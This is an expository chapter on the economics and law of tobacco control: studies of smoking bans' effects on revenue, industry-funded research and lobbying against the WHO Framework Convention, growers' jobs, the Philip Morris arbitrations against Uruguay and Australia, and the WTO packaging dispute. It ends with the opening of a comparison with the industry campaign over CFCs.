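Surveying owners is the least reliable way to measure a smoking ban's effect on revenue. An owner who expects a ban to hurt may blame it for any bad month that follows. After New York City restricted smoking in larger restaurants in 1995, 35 per cent of the restaurants subject to the law reported a decline in business, compared with 34 per cent of small restaurants and 36 per cent of restaurants with substantial alcohol sales, although the law exempted both groups. IARC's *Impact of smoke-free policies on businesses, the hospitality sector*, a review from the World Health Organization's cancer agency, describes this survey and counts 45 surveys of owners and managers. Of the 35 surveys without peer review, 25 reported losses, compared with one of the ten peer-reviewed surveys.

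Surveys of customers can also go wrong if they leave out people who don't currently visit. After Norway's national ban in 2004, 42 per cent of daily smokers said they went out less because of it and 18 per cent of non-smokers said they went out more. Because there were many more non-smokers, the changes cancelled out, with 12 per cent of all adults going out more and 12 per cent less.

The business cycle can distort the results of even a study that uses tax records. In October 2001, Hong Kong's bars and restaurants were already short of visitors because of the September 11 attacks, according to Morning Advertiser's *Hong Kong protest over proposed blanket smoking ban* (2001). If a ban had begun that month, a simple comparison of sales before and after would have made the ban look responsible for the slump.

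Suppose that Town A bans smoking in restaurants just as a recession starts, and a similar Town B has no ban. Comparing restaurant revenue in the two towns can separate the effect of the ban from that of the recession.

| | Restaurant sales in the year before | Restaurant sales in the year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A (ban) | $50 million | $46 million | −8% |
| Town B (no ban) | $80 million | $73.6 million | −8% |

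Restaurant sales in Town A fell by 8 per cent after the smoking ban, from $50 million to $46 million. Sales in Town B, which had no ban, fell by the same percentage. Town A's restaurant owners will naturally suspect the ban, but its estimated effect is zero, because Town A's sales would also have been $46 million if they had followed Town B's path.

The method assumes that sales in the two towns would otherwise have moved together and that the ban in one does not affect the other. Suppose instead that smokers take $1 million of business from Town A to Town B. Town A's sales are now $45 million and Town B's are $74.6 million, a fall of 6.75 per cent. If Town A's sales had fallen at the same rate, they would be about $46.6 million, so the estimated loss is $1.6 million. The ban actually cost Town A $1 million and did not reduce the two towns' combined sales. Researchers therefore need comparison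 towns far enough away that smokers will not drive there for dinner.

Brookline, Massachusetts, made its restaurants smoke-free in July 1994, and its restaurant sales fell by 2.5 per cent from the second quarter to the third. *Summary of Studies Assessing the Economic Impact of Smoke-Free Policies* (Scollo and Lal, 2004) reports that sales also fell in four comparison cities, and that Brookline had seen similar drops at the same time of year before the ban.

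Short or selected study periods cause a different error. Chico, California, banned smoking in bars in January 1997. Receipts at establishments that served spirits fell that year, but they had been falling since 1995. Anyone who looked only at those establishments in 1996 and 1997 could have presented the existing decline as a result of the ban. Studies that found no loss also had this weakness. The Brookline study covered only the first three months of the ban, and KPMG's first Ottawa report compared employment in June with employment in October. In the 2003 review, 39 of the 60 studies with other known funders failed at least one of the four criteria.

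### Later studies and the losses they found

By January 2008, Scollo and Lal had found 165 studies for the IARC review. Of the 49 that met the review's standards for a sound study, 47 found either no loss or a gain. Of the 37 that used official data but met only some of the standards, 19 reported losses.

The clearest losses were in gambling. Delaware's ban covered three racetracks with gambling machines, and a team of health researchers concluded that it had not reduced the machines' revenue. The economist Michael Pakko analysed the same data and found that revenue fell by nearly 13 per cent in the first year. He allowed for differences between all four seasons, whereas the first team had only separated winter from the rest of the year. He also corrected for the tendency of one quarter's revenue to resemble the last. IARC judged his approach more appropriate. In the Australian state of Victoria,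 spending on gambling machines fell by about 14 per cent after a ban in 2002, with South Australia as the comparison.

A loss to casinos is not necessarily a loss to the region, because gamblers may spend the money elsewhere. The Victorian researchers thought this likely, but they did not measure it. The treasury can still lose if it taxes gambling more heavily than other spending. Macau takes most of its public revenue from a levy of about 39 per cent on casino takings. GGRAsia reported that in 2015 KPMG forecast a large fall in Macau's GDP if the government banned smoking in casinos completely, but a fall of only 0.71 per cent if the casinos could keep smoking lounges. Macau's economy had already shrunk by a quarter in the first half of that year, so a simple before-and-after comparison could not have isolated the effect of a ban.

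Averages can also hide losses to particular kinds of business. After New Zealand's ban in late 2004, employment rose by 9 per cent in cafes and restaurants and by 24 per cent in bars and pubs, but fell by 8 per cent in clubs. Tiezzi notes that Germany's constitutional court overturned most of the state bans because they hurt small bars disproportionately. Most of those laws let a business set up a separate smoking room, which a one-room bar cannot do.

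The economists Durkan and McDowell re-examined part of the evidence before Ireland's ban, in the Office of Tobacco Control's *Smoke-Free Policies* (2004). They criticised even the studies based on objective data for reporting their statistical tests poorly and for ignoring how owners might respond to a ban. They concluded, more cautiously than the 2003 review, that there was little statistical evidence that a ban would significantly reduce sales, and that its effects would probably differ between types of outlet. The Irish agency that commissioned them supported the ban.

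Towns also choose whether to adopt a ban. Tiezzi explains that places with fewer smokers are more likely to restrict smoking, which can bias estimates of how much the laws reduce smoking. Estimates of restaurant sales may have a similar problem, because the effect of an early ban in a town with few smokers may show little about the effect of a later ban in a town with many.

### The reviewers' own interests and what funding can show

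Critics can reasonably object that the 2003 reviewers were not neutral. Scollo and Lal worked at a tobacco-control centre, and Glantz had helped write the advice to health campaigners about restaurant associations. The review's reference list names Glantz, Hyland or Scollo as an author on nine of the 21 studies it rated highest. The reviewers were therefore grading some of their own work, although they used published criteria and a blinded third assessor.

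The other 12 studies in that group also found no loss, so the result does not depend on the reviewers' own papers. Selective publication is harder to rule out. Scollo and colleagues concede that researchers who favour bans may be less likely to submit a study that finds a loss, and that the industry is unlikely to publish a study that finds no loss. Lal, at least, published an unwelcome result as a co-author of the Victorian gambling study.

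Poor data alone cannot explain the funding effect in these studies. Among those that relied only on subjective data, 24 of the 26 tobacco-funded studies reported a loss, compared with none of the 30 with other known funders. The difference could come from the choice of consultants, the wording of questions or the decision about what to release, but the totals are not enough to determine which mattered most.

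These figures do not show that any one tobacco-funded study is wrong, but they limit how much its conclusion should persuade anyone. If the best studies are right that restaurant bans cause no overall loss, then about 94 per cent of the industry's studies reported a loss that did not exist. Even if industry studies would always detect a real loss, one more report of a loss should raise an undecided reader's confidence that bans cause one only from 50 to about 52 per cent. A tobacco-funded study that found no loss would be far more informative, because its sponsor had no reason to want that answer.

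## The global tobacco treaty and the lawsuits over packaging

Disputes over smoking in restaurants took place town by town, but from 1999 the tobacco companies faced a proposed treaty that would commit whole countries to reducing tobacco use. They predicted that it would damage national economies, especially in poor countries that grow tobacco. The prediction was wrong for most countries but partly right for a few. After the treaty came into force, the companies and several governments used investment and trade law to challenge new rules on cigarette packs.

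### What the treaty requires

The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control is the first treaty negotiated under the World Health Organization's constitution. During the 1990s, smoking was declining in many rich countries, while a few multinational tobacco companies used freer trade and foreign investment to expand in developing countries and eastern Europe. Although most of the treaty's measures are matters of domestic law, Burci (2020), in *The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, gives two reasons for having a treaty. Agreed international standards would help governments resist industry pressure, and a health minister could cite treaty obligations when asking cabinet colleagues for money and support.

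Negotiators met six times between October 2000 and February 2003, and about 170 countries took part in at least one session. They agreed on almost no text in the first four sessions. Many delegates were health officials with no experience of treaty talks, and they refused to weaken measures they considered essential. The chairman revived the talks in 2002 by writing his own draft. The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted the treaty on 21 May 2003, and it entered into force on 27 February 2005, after 40 countries had ratified it. By January 2020 it had 181 parties, including most countries that make or export tobacco. The United States has signed but not ratified it.

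Parties to the treaty must protect people from smoke in indoor public places, ban misleading descriptions such as "light" and "mild", and ban or restrict advertising. Health warnings must cover at least 30 per cent of the main surfaces of a pack and should cover half or more. The provisions on tobacco tax are mostly recommendations rather than requirements. Under Article 17, parties are also expected to promote economically viable alternatives for tobacco growers.

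These duties are legally binding, and a country cannot use a reservation to exempt itself from any of them when it joins. But the Convention has no penalty for a country that ignores them, which *Framing health and foreign policy* identifies as a weakness. Its article on disputes asks parties to settle them peacefully or to accept arbitration if they wish. No party had accepted arbitration by 2020. Penalties for tobacco companies come from the national laws that parties pass to comply. The parties usually meet every two years and adopt guidelines on how to carry out each article. The guidelines are not binding, but courts can use them to interpret the treaty.

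### The companies' campaign against it

Weishaar, Collin and colleagues (2012), in *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector*, reviewed more than 4,500 internal company documents and analysed 1,366 of them. British American Tobacco (BAT), which produced most of the documents they cite, feared the treaty's influence on national laws as well as its direct effects. The companies told governments, including those of Greece and Zimbabwe, that the treaty would cost farmers their wages, reduce rural employment and destroy revenue from the tobacco crop.

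Tobacco companies had made such economic arguments before. *Manage and mitigate punitive regulatory measures* recounts that in 1983 BAT presented senior officials of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and delegates from developing countries with studies of tobacco's contribution to farm employment, export profits and tax revenue.

The companies also argued that poor countries had more urgent health problems. Roger Bate, an economist with long-standing ties to the industry, proposed recruiting malaria researchers to create tension between rich and poor countries. *‘Public enemy no. 1’* reports that BAT had earlier sponsored concerts and football matches for AIDS awareness in Argentina while the country hosted a world conference on tobacco and health. The comparison had some basis, since malaria and AIDS were killing millions of people. But it assumed that governments had to choose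 between fighting these diseases and controlling tobacco, although a tobacco tax brings in money that a health ministry could spend on malaria.

Some of the documents contradict what the companies said publicly. According to two legal analyses that BAT commissioned, WHO had the authority to negotiate a tobacco treaty, but the company continued to question it. Philip Morris publicly described itself as broadly sympathetic to the Convention while looking for third parties who could oppose it more aggressively. The documents that Weishaar and colleagues quote show that the companies valued the economic argument about jobs, but they contain no private admission that it was false.

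BAT wanted to slow the negotiations so that governments would have time to consider the effect on "jobs and money". One method was to have friendly governments request an economic impact assessment, which BAT had already promoted in the EU. Weishaar and colleagues found no evidence that these delaying tactics were particularly successful. The industry seems to have done better inside individual governments. Gruning (2012) concluded that Germany played a major part in the effort to weaken the treaty, after the industry had set the finance and trade ministries against the health ministry.

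### The International Tobacco Growers' Association

The International Tobacco Growers' Association (ITGA), founded in 1984, describes itself as a non-profit organisation that presents the cause of millions of tobacco farmers. But TobaccoTactics' *International Tobacco Growers Association*, a page by critics of the industry, quotes a 1988 BAT memorandum proposing that manufacturers control the association's main funding to ensure that it "stuck to politics". Under the proposal, the association could "front" for their lobbying of WHO in the developing world.

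The manufacturers had a commercial reason to confine the growers' association to politics. They buy their leaf from growers, and a strong international union of growers might have demanded higher prices. Industry papers from the period record a worry that growers would "gang up on manufacturers". During the treaty negotiations, the BAT manager responsible for the company's relationship with the association wrote that it was supposed to work for BAT "at extreme arms length" and that he wanted BAT to control it.

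The association therefore fits the definition of a front group. But its members included real farmers whose incomes were at risk, and its economic claims need to be answered on their merits.

### Whose jobs were at risk

The tobacco industry estimated that 33 million people worked in tobacco farming worldwide, including about 15 million in China and 3.5 million in India. *Curbing the Epidemic* (Jha 1999), the World Bank's report on the economics of tobacco control, pointed out that this total included seasonal and part-time workers, farmers' relatives, and farmers who also grew other crops.

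A more serious fault was that industry studies treated every job that tobacco supports as one that tobacco control would destroy. People who stop buying cigarettes usually spend the money on something else. Suppose that smokers in a country spend $100 million a year on locally made cigarettes, which supports 2,000 jobs, and that the same spending on food, clothes and transport would support 2,200. If everyone quits and spends the money on those instead, an industry study will report 2,000 lost jobs. The country gains 200 jobs overall, although the people who lose work may not be the ones who get the new jobs.

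The World Bank's report collected studies that tried to measure this net effect. Some of the results were as follows:

| Country and base year | What the study assumed | Net change in jobs |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 1990 | Spending on tobacco falls by 40% | +0.5% |
| United States, 1993 | All domestic consumption ends | 0% |
| South Africa, 1995 | All domestic consumption ends | +0.4% |
| Bangladesh, 1994 | All domestic consumption ends | +18.7% |
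| Zimbabwe, 1980 | All domestic consumption and production end | −12.4% |

The figure for Bangladesh covers only the formal economy and is based on the assumption that the country imported nearly all its cigarettes. That is hard to reconcile with another passage of the report, which lists Bangladesh among countries where tobacco accounted for 2.5 to 5 per cent of manufacturing output. The results for the richer countries are small and more plausible, though the US study predicted net losses in the tobacco-growing states.

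Zimbabwe is different because it exported most of its crop. If smokers in Germany quit, they spend the money on other things, mostly in Germany, and Zimbabwean farmers get none of it. Jha accepted that a few countries that depend heavily on leaf exports, such as Zimbabwe and Malawi, could suffer net losses. The estimate of 12.4 per cent assumes that all tobacco farming stops at once, and it uses data that were already 19 years old. If production instead fell by 1 per cent a year, it would be 9.6 per cent lower after ten years. On the simple assumption that jobs fall in proportion, Zimbabwe would lose about 1.2 per cent of its jobs over the decade.

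Export earnings are a harder problem for Malawi, where tobacco has for decades brought in around half of export income. At that share, a 10 per cent fall in tobacco export income would cut the total by 5 per cent. Malawi would then have less foreign currency to pay for imported fuel, fertiliser and medicine, even if displaced farmers found other work at home.

Malawi had not suffered such a fall by 2010, five years after the Convention took effect. Its tobacco exports rose from 113,000 tonnes in 1998 to more than 150,000 tonnes in 2010, though they might have grown faster without the treaty. Much tobacco farming was moving from the United States and Europe to poorer countries, so Malawi could gain even without rapid growth in world demand.

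Tobacco farmers are a small share of Brazil's workforce, but they are spread across many municipalities. In 2025 SindiTabaco, a Brazilian tobacco industry body, asked the government to consider 138,000 farmers and more than 525 municipalities. The farmers make up a little over 0.1 per cent of Brazil's roughly 100 million workers, or about 0.6 per cent if four people work on each farm. But the 525 municipalities are more than 9 per cent of Brazil's total. They have an average of about 260 tobacco farmers each, and many are in the far south. A slow decline in tobacco farming would barely change national employment figures but could still ruin a small town. This local concentration also explains why politicians from those areas take the industry's side.

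Several studies have found that officials overestimate the benefits of growing tobacco. In an article reposted by Third World Network, researchers who worked in Kenya, Malawi and Zambia judged that governments exaggerated tobacco's economic value. Some of the officials and others interviewed for *The institutional context of tobacco production in Zambia* defended the crop on the grounds that Zambians hardly smoke, although 24 per cent of Zambian men smoked in 2013.

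The World Bank's answer on tax revenue was strong for tax increases, but it does not apply to smoking bans or pack warnings. Because smokers are addicted, a tax increase reduces their consumption by a smaller proportion than it raises the price. In the United Kingdom, each 1 per cent increase in tobacco tax raised revenue by 0.6 to 0.9 per cent, and revenue kept growing while annual sales fell from 138 billion cigarettes to 80 billion over three decades. If a ban or warning leads people to quit and tax rates stay the same, the treasury loses money. The British employment study assumed that the government would replace this lost revenue with taxes on other goods.

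The World Bank was not neutral either, since it was a partner of WHO, which wanted a treaty. The ITGA commissioned a hostile review of the Bank's work. The Bank also wrongly forecast that the number of smokers would rise from 1.1 billion to more than 1.6 billion by 2025, and its assurance that farmers would have a market for many years was partly based on this forecast. Researchers on the Global Burden of Disease study counted only 1.14 billion smokers in 2019. The sudden market collapse that the growers feared did not happen either.

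### Philip Morris and the Czech budget

In November 2000 the consulting firm Arthur D. Little completed a study for Philip Morris's Czech subsidiary, *Public Finance Balance of Smoking in the Czech Republic*, which estimated that the state had gained 5.8 billion koruna, or about $150 million, from smoking in 1999. The Wall Street Journal revealed the study in July 2001, causing outrage that it counted the money the state saved when smokers died early as a gain. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids quoted Eva Kralikova, a Czech public health leader, who said that by this logic the government should kill people on the day they retired.

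The main items in the study, in millions of koruna and rounded, were these:

| Item | Effect on public finances |
|---|---|
| Tobacco taxes and duties | +20,270 |
| Savings on health care, pensions and housing from early deaths | +1,193 |
| Income tax lost because of early deaths | −1,367 |
| Health care, sick leave and fires | −14,280 |
| Balance | +5,815 |

On the study's own figures, early deaths were thus a net loss to the treasury, because the income tax lost when smokers died exceeded the savings by 174 million koruna. Nearly everyone missed this. *Tobacco company claims that smokers help the economy* (Kmietowicz, 2001) attributed the whole gain to premature deaths. *Morris study blasted* (CNN, 2001) and *Smoking helps Czech budget, Philip Morris-funded study reveals* (Radio Prague) correctly mentioned taxes as well, and Radio Prague gave them as the main gain.

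The positive balance came from the tobacco taxes. Excise duty alone, at 15.6 billion koruna, covered all the costs the study counted. But a tax on smokers moves their money to the state and does not make the country richer. The consultants admitted that they had left out the private costs of smoking and that nobody could use the result to judge whether smoking was good for society. They also counted only one year, although they knew that smoking can take 30 years to cause disease.

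It was legitimate to ask whether smokers cost a health system more over their lifetimes. An IMF summary (1999) called the question controversial, and according to the World Bank's report, smokers' lifetime costs were probably somewhat higher. Philip Morris had disclosed its role in the study. The study's weakness was its choice of question, since its method is likely to show a surplus for a country with high cigarette taxes. The company apologised for the study later in July 2001.

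### Whether health should come before trade

A law banning certain packs or ingredients restricts what foreign companies can sell, so it may conflict with trade agreements. Many delegations wanted the Convention to give public health priority in such a conflict. Its operative articles do not do this, and the tobacco companies are only partly responsible for the omission.

According to Mamudu (2009), in *Tobacco Industry Activities to influence the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, tobacco companies first supported a clause against arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination in trade during the treaty talks. After negotiators deleted it, the companies worked to keep any explicit trade provision out of the treaty. This suited them because existing trade agreements would continue to apply in full.

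Russia and Turkey, two governments that BAT regarded as allies, rejected proposals to put the Convention above trade agreements. Some countries that wanted a strong treaty also opposed them. They feared that governments would use health as a pretext to protect domestic producers, and that a new treaty might let a country escape its obligations under an older one. Some health advocates agreed to drop the subject because they expected future disputes to be resolved in favor of health anyway. The final text encourages parties to adopt stricter measures if they are consistent with international law.

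The optimists had a precedent in a 1990 trade panel ruling that Thailand could not ban imported cigarettes, but could tax cigarettes, ban their advertising and require strong warnings if it treated domestic and foreign brands alike. In 2002 a joint report by WHO and the World Trade Organization (WTO) found that none of the measures proposed for the Convention was inherently inconsistent with WTO rules.

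BAT kept predicting that the treaty would conflict with trade rules. It hired a public affairs firm to write short papers for ministers, and the plan for them referred to a claim that the WHO measures broke "articles X, Y and Z" of the WTO. The placeholders suggest that BAT had chosen its conclusion before it knew which rules applied. But they may just have been shorthand in a planning document, and most of the industry's legal analyses remain confidential.

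### Punta del Este, 2010

When the parties met in Punta del Este, Uruguay, in November 2010, they considered draft guidelines on cigarette ingredients, which recommended restricting those that make tobacco more attractive, such as sweeteners and flavourings. The ITGA told farmers that the guidelines would in effect ban burley, a leaf common in American-style cigarettes. TobaccoTactics quotes the ITGA's claim that they "could wipe out the livelihoods of millions of tobacco growers".

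The draft did not ban any type of leaf, but the growers' fear had some basis. Manufacturers add sugars and flavourings to cigarettes that contain burley, so restricting these additives might reduce demand for the leaf. Canada had banned most flavourings in 2009, but Canadians mainly smoke cigarettes made from Virginia leaf, so that ban could not show how restrictions would affect burley growers. Nobody had good evidence for a figure in the millions.

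The campaign began months earlier. In June the association brought farmers from six Asian countries to a forum in Indonesia, which was not a party to the Convention, and it later collected signatures from growers around the world. Brazil, the Philippines, Tanzania, Zambia, and two countries that were not parties at the time, Malawi and Zimbabwe, sent much larger delegations than usual, some with officials from agriculture ministries and tobacco boards. It is unknown whether the industry paid for any of this travel, but the association's chief executive told reporters that the campaign had received "some support" from the industry.

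Arguments based on doubt and on economic harm both came up at the meeting. Tanzania and Zambia wanted to remove the word "palatability" from the text until researchers had found better ways to measure it. Other delegations, including those of Thailand and Uganda, wanted to adopt the text. Because the parties decide by consensus, they compromised by adopting it as "partial guidelines". The industry had therefore weakened the text's status, but the parties also approved a progress report on alternatives to tobacco growing, which the ITGA had asked them to reject.

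### Geneva, 2025

The ITGA and national growers' groups were still making the case in November 2025, when the parties met in Geneva. TobaccoTactics' *Interference around COP 11 & MOP 4* lists statements from dozens of organisations. An alliance of Philippine legislators from tobacco-growing provinces called proposals such as production quotas and a gradual end to tobacco sales an "economic death sentence". The president of the European growers' union predicted thousands of lost jobs and more smuggling. Many other groups, some with industry funding, argued that the Convention should encourage smokers to switch to vapes and nicotine pouches.

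That last argument raises a separate scientific question, and a person can believe it without taking tobacco money. The economic claims are easier to assess because the proposals being discussed went further than those of the 1990s. The World Bank's reassurance depended on demand falling slowly. A quota or an end to sales could reduce production much faster, which would make the old studies less reassuring for farmers. However, the parties had not adopted such measures when the legislators complained.

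### Article 5.3 and the growers' complaint of exclusion

Article 5.3 of the Convention requires parties to protect their tobacco policies from the commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry, in accordance with national law. Guidelines from 2008 recommend that officials meet the industry only when strictly necessary and do so openly. Burci describes the article as a political statement that delegitimises a whole industry, and few other treaties contain anything like it. Under the article, the industry's past conduct, which a US court later called fraud, in 2006, is a reason to deny it a normal part in making policy.

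Article 5.3 has done more to keep the industry's representatives out of the conference room than to keep out their views. In 2025 a group of Brazilian legislators and tobacco organisations travelled to Geneva, failed to get into the sessions, and met Brazil's ambassador to the UN there several times. Before the conference, the government of Honduras met BAT and Philip Morris to coordinate the country's position, which is hard to reconcile with Article 5.3. Some delegations include people from the industry. China's 2010 delegation included six representatives of its state-owned tobacco monopoly.

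The National Committee Against Smoking's *Delegations implicated in blocking WHO international negotiations* (2025) reports that an investigation by the news outlet The Examination found the Philippine delegation had played a decisive part in paralysing the previous conference, in Panama. Most of this evidence comes from opponents of the industry, who look for failures, and it cannot show how much influence the companies would have had without the treaty's article on industry interference. Comparing strict and lax countries would not settle that either, because a government with a strong health ministry is more likely both to keep its distance from the industry and to pass tobacco laws.

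The growers say Article 5.3 silences them too. The ITGA applied unsuccessfully for observer status at the Panama conference, and its president said the Convention's officials were deliberately excluding farmers. In 2025 an Indian farmers' federation complained that growers had become "victims of policy decisions taken without their voice". A democratic government would normally listen to people whose livelihood it proposes to change. The parties accepted this in 2010, when they approved the principle that growers and workers should take part at every stage of policy on alternative crops.

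The growers' second grievance is about money. During the original negotiations, tobacco-producing developing countries demanded guaranteed financial support as a condition of joining. Rich countries refused because they did not want to pay what might amount to farm subsidies. Article 17 therefore supports alternatives for growers without specifying who will pay for them.

The ITGA is a poor representative for farmers who want to leave tobacco. According to an industry document from 1988, its task was to combat "idiotic crop-substitution", and it still opposes the Convention's work on alternatives. Governments could hear growers through organisations that take no money from manufacturers, or put farmers on their own delegations. Either would take more work than refusing one association, and fully independent growers' groups may be hard to find in remote districts where a leaf company supplies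 the seed and credit and is the only buyer.

### Philip Morris against Uruguay

Trade disputes are usually between governments, but many investment treaties let a foreign company sue a government directly. In February 2010 Philip Morris used a treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay to challenge two Uruguayan rules before a World Bank arbitration centre. One required health warnings to cover 80 per cent of the front and back of each pack, up from 50 per cent. The other allowed only one variety of each brand, which Uruguay introduced because smokers might think Marlboro Gold was safer than Marlboro Red. The company's local subsidiary stopped selling seven of its 13 varieties.

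Philip Morris argued that Uruguay had in effect taken its trademarks without compensation and had treated it unfairly. It eventually asked for about $22 million. *Addressing NCDs* calls the disputed measure plain packaging, but logos and brand colours could still appear on the remaining fifth of the pack.

The tribunal rejected every claim on 8 July 2016. It held that registering a trademark lets a company stop others from using the mark but gives it no absolute right to use the mark itself. It also found that the subsidiary had kept most of the value of its business, and that a government regulating in good faith to protect health does not have to compensate those who suffer losses as a result. It rejected the fairness claim because Uruguay had made no promise to leave its tobacco rules unchanged and the rules were a reasonable response to a real problem.

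WHO submitted evidence in support of Uruguay. The tribunal accepted that a small country could rely on the evidence behind the Convention without commissioning its own studies. Uruguay also did not have to prove that the two rules had reduced smoking. The ruling therefore offers little support to companies that demand local proof before a rule can apply.

One of the three arbitrators partly dissented, so Philip Morris's case was not entirely frivolous. He accepted the large warnings but thought the limit of one variety per brand was arbitrary, since no other country had such a rule and the Convention did not require it. He also thought that contradictory decisions by two Uruguayan courts had denied the company justice.

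Uruguay won the case after spending about $10.3 million on its defence, and the tribunal ordered Philip Morris to pay $7 million of that. This left $3.3 million uncovered, although the foundation of former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg had helped with the cost. Philip Morris also spent about $17 million on its own lawyers and experts and had to pay the tribunal's fees of about $1.5 million. In total, the case cost the company more than $25 million, which was more than it had sought from Uruguay.

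No company would bring such a case for the money alone if it expected those costs. The company may have misjudged the costs, and it initially also asked the tribunal to suspend the rules. But such a claim makes more commercial sense if it also discourages other governments from copying the law.

### Philip Morris against Australia

In April 2010 Australia announced that it would require plain packaging. From December 2012 every cigarette pack had to be the same drab brown, with large graphic warnings and the brand name in a standard typeface. Tobacco companies challenged the law in three places and lost each time, on different grounds.

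In the first case, Japan Tobacco and British American Tobacco argued before Australia's High Court that the government had taken their property, for which the constitution requires fair compensation. The court ruled against them six to one in 2012. The majority held that the packaging law restricted what the companies could do with their trademarks, but that the government had not acquired any property.

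The second challenge was an investment claim under a treaty between Australia and Hong Kong. Philip Morris's Hong Kong company had acquired the group's Australian business in February 2011, ten months after the government's announcement, and gave notice of its claim in June. In December 2015 the tribunal refused to hear the case. It found that Philip Morris had abused its rights by restructuring mainly to gain the treaty's protection when a dispute was already foreseeable. The tribunal did not decide whether plain packaging was lawful, so the ruling offered little protection to another government facing an investor that had owned its local business for years.

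Australia spent about A$24 million on the case and recovered half of that from Philip Morris. The proceedings lasted more than four years without reaching the question in dispute.

### The dispute at the World Trade Organization

Only governments can bring a case at the WTO. Ukraine, Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia filed complaints against Australia in 2012 and 2013. Ukraine, which did not export tobacco to Australia, suspended its case in 2015. BAT and Philip Morris acknowledged helping some of the complainants with legal costs.

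WTO rules allow a country to restrict trade to protect health, but *Framing international trade and chronic disease* explains that panels have applied a strict test of necessity. A government must show that the measure helps to protect health and that no less restrictive alternative would work. The complainants argued that plain packaging did not reduce smoking and that higher taxes or a higher minimum age for buying cigarettes would restrict trade less. They also argued that plain packaging unjustifiably hindered the use of trademarks.

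A WTO panel rejected the complaints in June 2018. It found that plain packaging, together with the larger warnings, helped reduce tobacco use, and that the alternatives would not have replaced that effect. Australia already used taxes and age limits, and could combine them with a packaging law. The panel also found that Australia had good enough reasons for restricting the use of trademarks. Honduras and the Dominican Republic appealed, and the WTO's Appellate Body upheld the outcome in June 2020, more than eight years after the first complaint. The WTO does not award legal costs, so Australia paid its own.

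Of the international cases, only this one tested plain packaging on its merits. Australian officials and academics quoted in *What Generates Attention to Health in Trade Policy-Making?* credited the Convention with helping the country defend its tobacco laws. The negotiators who had agreed to leave trade out of the treaty turned out to be right about the result, but establishing that took a wealthy government most of a decade.

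### Evidence of regulatory chill

A government that drops a law because it fears being sued may never say so, and the dropped law does not appear in the statistics. Most evidence of regulatory chill therefore comes from single cases.

In mid-2010, a few months after Philip Morris filed its claim, Uruguay's new government said it was considering smaller warnings. It kept the 80 per cent rule after Bloomberg's foundation offered help. Namibia passed a tobacco law in 2010, and tobacco companies warned the government that the law broke trade treaties. The New York Times reported in December 2013 that Namibia had still not put the law into effect because it feared an expensive legal fight.

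Governments sometimes warn each other against tobacco laws. In 2014, when Jamaica and Ireland were preparing such laws, the United States claimed that they would violate intellectual property obligations, according to *Corporate power and the international trade regime*. Ireland still passed its plain packaging law in March 2015. Such objections became more common over time. *WHO response to WTO member state challenges* counted 93 challenges to tobacco, food and drink rules in one WTO committee between 1995 and 2016, with none in the first year and a peak of 14 in 2014. However, raising a concern in a committee takes little effort, and the count does not show how many governments changed their policies.

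New Zealand offers the clearest evidence of delay, because its government said publicly that it was waiting. In February 2013 it announced that it would introduce plain packaging, but only after the legal challenges to Australia's law were decided. Parliament passed the law in September 2016, nine months after Philip Morris lost its investment claim against Australia, and the new packs became compulsory in March 2018. The litigation does not account for all five years, since any such law needs drafting and a transition period. The United Kingdom faced the same legal uncertainty but approved its plain packaging regulations in March 2015, before any of the international tribunals had ruled.

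## The ozone and climate treaties: similar campaigns, opposite results

The United States joined the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that limits chemicals that harm the ozone layer, after a unanimous Senate vote in March 1988. In 2001 it abandoned the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) contrasts Ronald Reagan's pleasure at ratifying the first treaty with George W. Bush's objection that the second "would cause serious harm to the U.S. economy". American companies at first fought both kinds of rule by claiming that the science was unsettled and that the economy would suffer. The largest producer of the ozone-destroying chemicals then changed sides, while the main oil trade association kept fighting.

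### The campaign to keep CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are non-toxic, inexpensive chemicals that companies used to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, blow insulating foam and clean electronic parts. DuPont sold them as Freon, and by the mid-1970s it owned more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine converts ozone into oxygen without being used up, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground, where it can cause skin cancer and damage crops.

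Nobody had yet measured such a loss of ozone. DuPont told Congress and regulators that they could safely wait two or three years for more research, and it joined other chemical companies in paying $3 million to $5 million for studies by university scientists. It also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

The industry made its economic claim at the same time. A company spokesman said CFC-related industries accounted for more than $8 billion a year of the US economy and more than 200,000 jobs, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a history for which DuPont officials gave interviews and information. Like the tobacco industry's count of farm workers, these figures covered everything connected with the product. People would still buy refrigerators after a ban on CFCs, so manufacturers would still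 need workers to make them.

Shoppers and consumer-goods companies moved faster than Congress. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and others followed. Oregon banned the sprays, and federal agencies proposed to phase out most aerosol uses. European governments rejected this approach, and by one estimate the American producers lost 20 per cent of the global market as a result.

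In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend the limits to other uses. DuPont helped to organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a trade association of producers and users that opposed new rules, though this was hard to tell from its name. The Alliance did not have to do much to resist the proposal, because the scientific case for regulation weakened. The National Academy of Sciences had predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer, but in its 1982 and 1983 reports it estimated a loss of only 2 to 4 per cent. Much of the doubt in these years was therefore honest, and independent scientists shared it.

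DuPont's position on substitutes is harder to defend. In 1980 it published findings that several alternatives were environmentally safe and suitable for some uses. It then stopped funding the research because customers would not pay more for a substitute while they could still buy ordinary CFCs. Greenpeace's hostile case study, *Du Pont*, blames the decision on Reagan's election, which removed the political pressure. Both explanations can be true. A regulator who asked in 1983 whether replacements were available would have been told, accurately, that for most uses they were not. But no company would bring a more expensive product to market until a rule created demand for it, so substitutes were scarce partly because there was no rule.

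### Why DuPont changed its position

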